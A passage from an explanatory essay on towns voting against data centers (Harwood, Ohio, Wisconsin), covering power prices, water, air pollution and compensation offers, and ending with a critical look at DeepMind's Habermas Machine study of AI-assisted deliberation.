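The exception, Harwood, is a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there. Several headlines nonetheless treated the rejection as a vote for data centers. The mayor, who opposed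 the measure, objected to calling the vote a referendum on data centers.

The residents behind the measure say they learned of the project about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, that July. The company replied that it holds town halls and private meetings well beyond what the law requires. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the measure's supporters blame a campaign against it for much of their defeat. The industry won in Harwood, but the vote only kept the existing approval process, and no town voted to invite a data center in.

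### Bills, water and air

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes many of the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. The complaint about bills is true in some places and false in others, because a large new customer can raise or lower prices. Suppose a power system costs $100 million a year and sells 1 million megawatt-hours at $100 each. A data center then buys another 500,000 megawatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $20 million in annual costs, the average price falls to $80, because the data center helps pay for wires that already exist. If serving it requires new power plants and lines costing $80 million a year, the average price rises to $120.

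American evidence shows both effects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices had tended to rise less over the previous five years in states where demand grew. But costs can rise when spare capacity runs out. PJM, the grid operator for all of Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, holds auctions in which power plants bid to be available when demand peaks. For the year beginning in June 2025, the total cost jumped to $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of it to existing and expected data centers. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay a large part of it. Ohio's voters therefore had good reason to connect data centers with their bills.

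A local ban on data centers does little to prevent higher electricity prices. If the developer builds in the next county, the same grid has to serve the same demand, and residents of the town that banned the data center still pay the higher prices.

The effects of water use and noise are more local, so a ban does protect residents from them. American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, only around 0.1% of what public water systems supply, but one site can still be a heavy burden on a small town. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided that projects using more than 500,000 gallons a day, about as much as 6,000 Americans use at home, will need their approval. Dotson adds that developers often choose places where water is already scarce.

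The air pollution a data center causes depends mostly on the source of its electricity. A data center that draws a constant 1,000 megawatts uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year. At the death rates used earlier for each energy source, supplying it entirely from gas would cause about 26 deaths a year, and from coal about 220. Nuclear, wind or solar power would cause less than one. Most of the victims would live downwind of the power plants, which may be far from the data center, so these people may have no vote on whether it is built.

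### What developers and states offer in return

Data centers can bring jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Their strongest local allies are the building trades unions, whose members are working on a huge number of these projects, according to PBS. Most of that work ends once the centers are built. Rogelberg reports that companies such as OpenAI are now trying to rebrand data centers and are promising perks to the towns that host them.

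Some offers and rules address the complaint about bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. In 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for lines nobody needs. PBS reports that Michigan, Oregon and Minnesota passed laws to keep data centers from undermining the states' requirements for emissions-free electricity by 2040.

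Ohioans voted for bans anyway, more than a year after the regulators' order. Perhaps few of them had heard of the order, and it does nothing about noise or the cost of PJM's auctions. Compensating people should be easier for a data center than for a carbon tax, because a data center has one identifiable and usually rich owner. But residents seem to lack a credible promise of compensation, and it is hard for a developer to make one after starting with a confidentiality agreement.

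A few of the measures were meant to solve that problem without a ban. Perry, Ohio, will require developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees, Bonatesta reports. With money held as a guarantee, residents don't have to trust the company or the next council. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over tax incentives, according to MultiState.

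### Can AI help people agree?

If political disagreement is the main barrier, AI might help with that directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and equal discussion can lead people to agreement.

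Small groups of people in Britain considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used those predicted rankings to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the leading ones. Members criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for them to choose from.

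The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement among members also rose by about eight percentage points on average. Successful statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's opinion. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

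The 56 to 44 preference is modest, and the study doesn't show that AI beats a professional mediator, because the human mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random. The system didn't check facts, and members never spoke to one another. People may also refuse to use such a system. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse.

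The larger limitation is that people can agree with a statement without accepting what it would mean for them. Five residents might all endorse the sentence "Our county should accept data centers that pay for their own power, and the nearest neighbors should be compensated." One of them may live 400 meters from the site, and she hasn't yet accepted the noise, a particular sum of money or the risk that the payments stop. Similarly, most Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, but the government still lost votes near the turbines. A more informative experiment would have some groups use the AI mediator and others a trained human mediator, and then ask every member to vote on a real site with a stated payment.

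AI could help more reliably by reducing uncertainty. With the right data, an AI system might estimate what a heat pump would cost in each of millions of homes. In the example of 100 voters, this certainty would let the reform pass, but the 40 losers would then know they were going to lose and would still want compensation.

Neither use of AI would have helped the people of Harwood in the summer of 2025, because their mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement and they didn't know there was anything to discuss.
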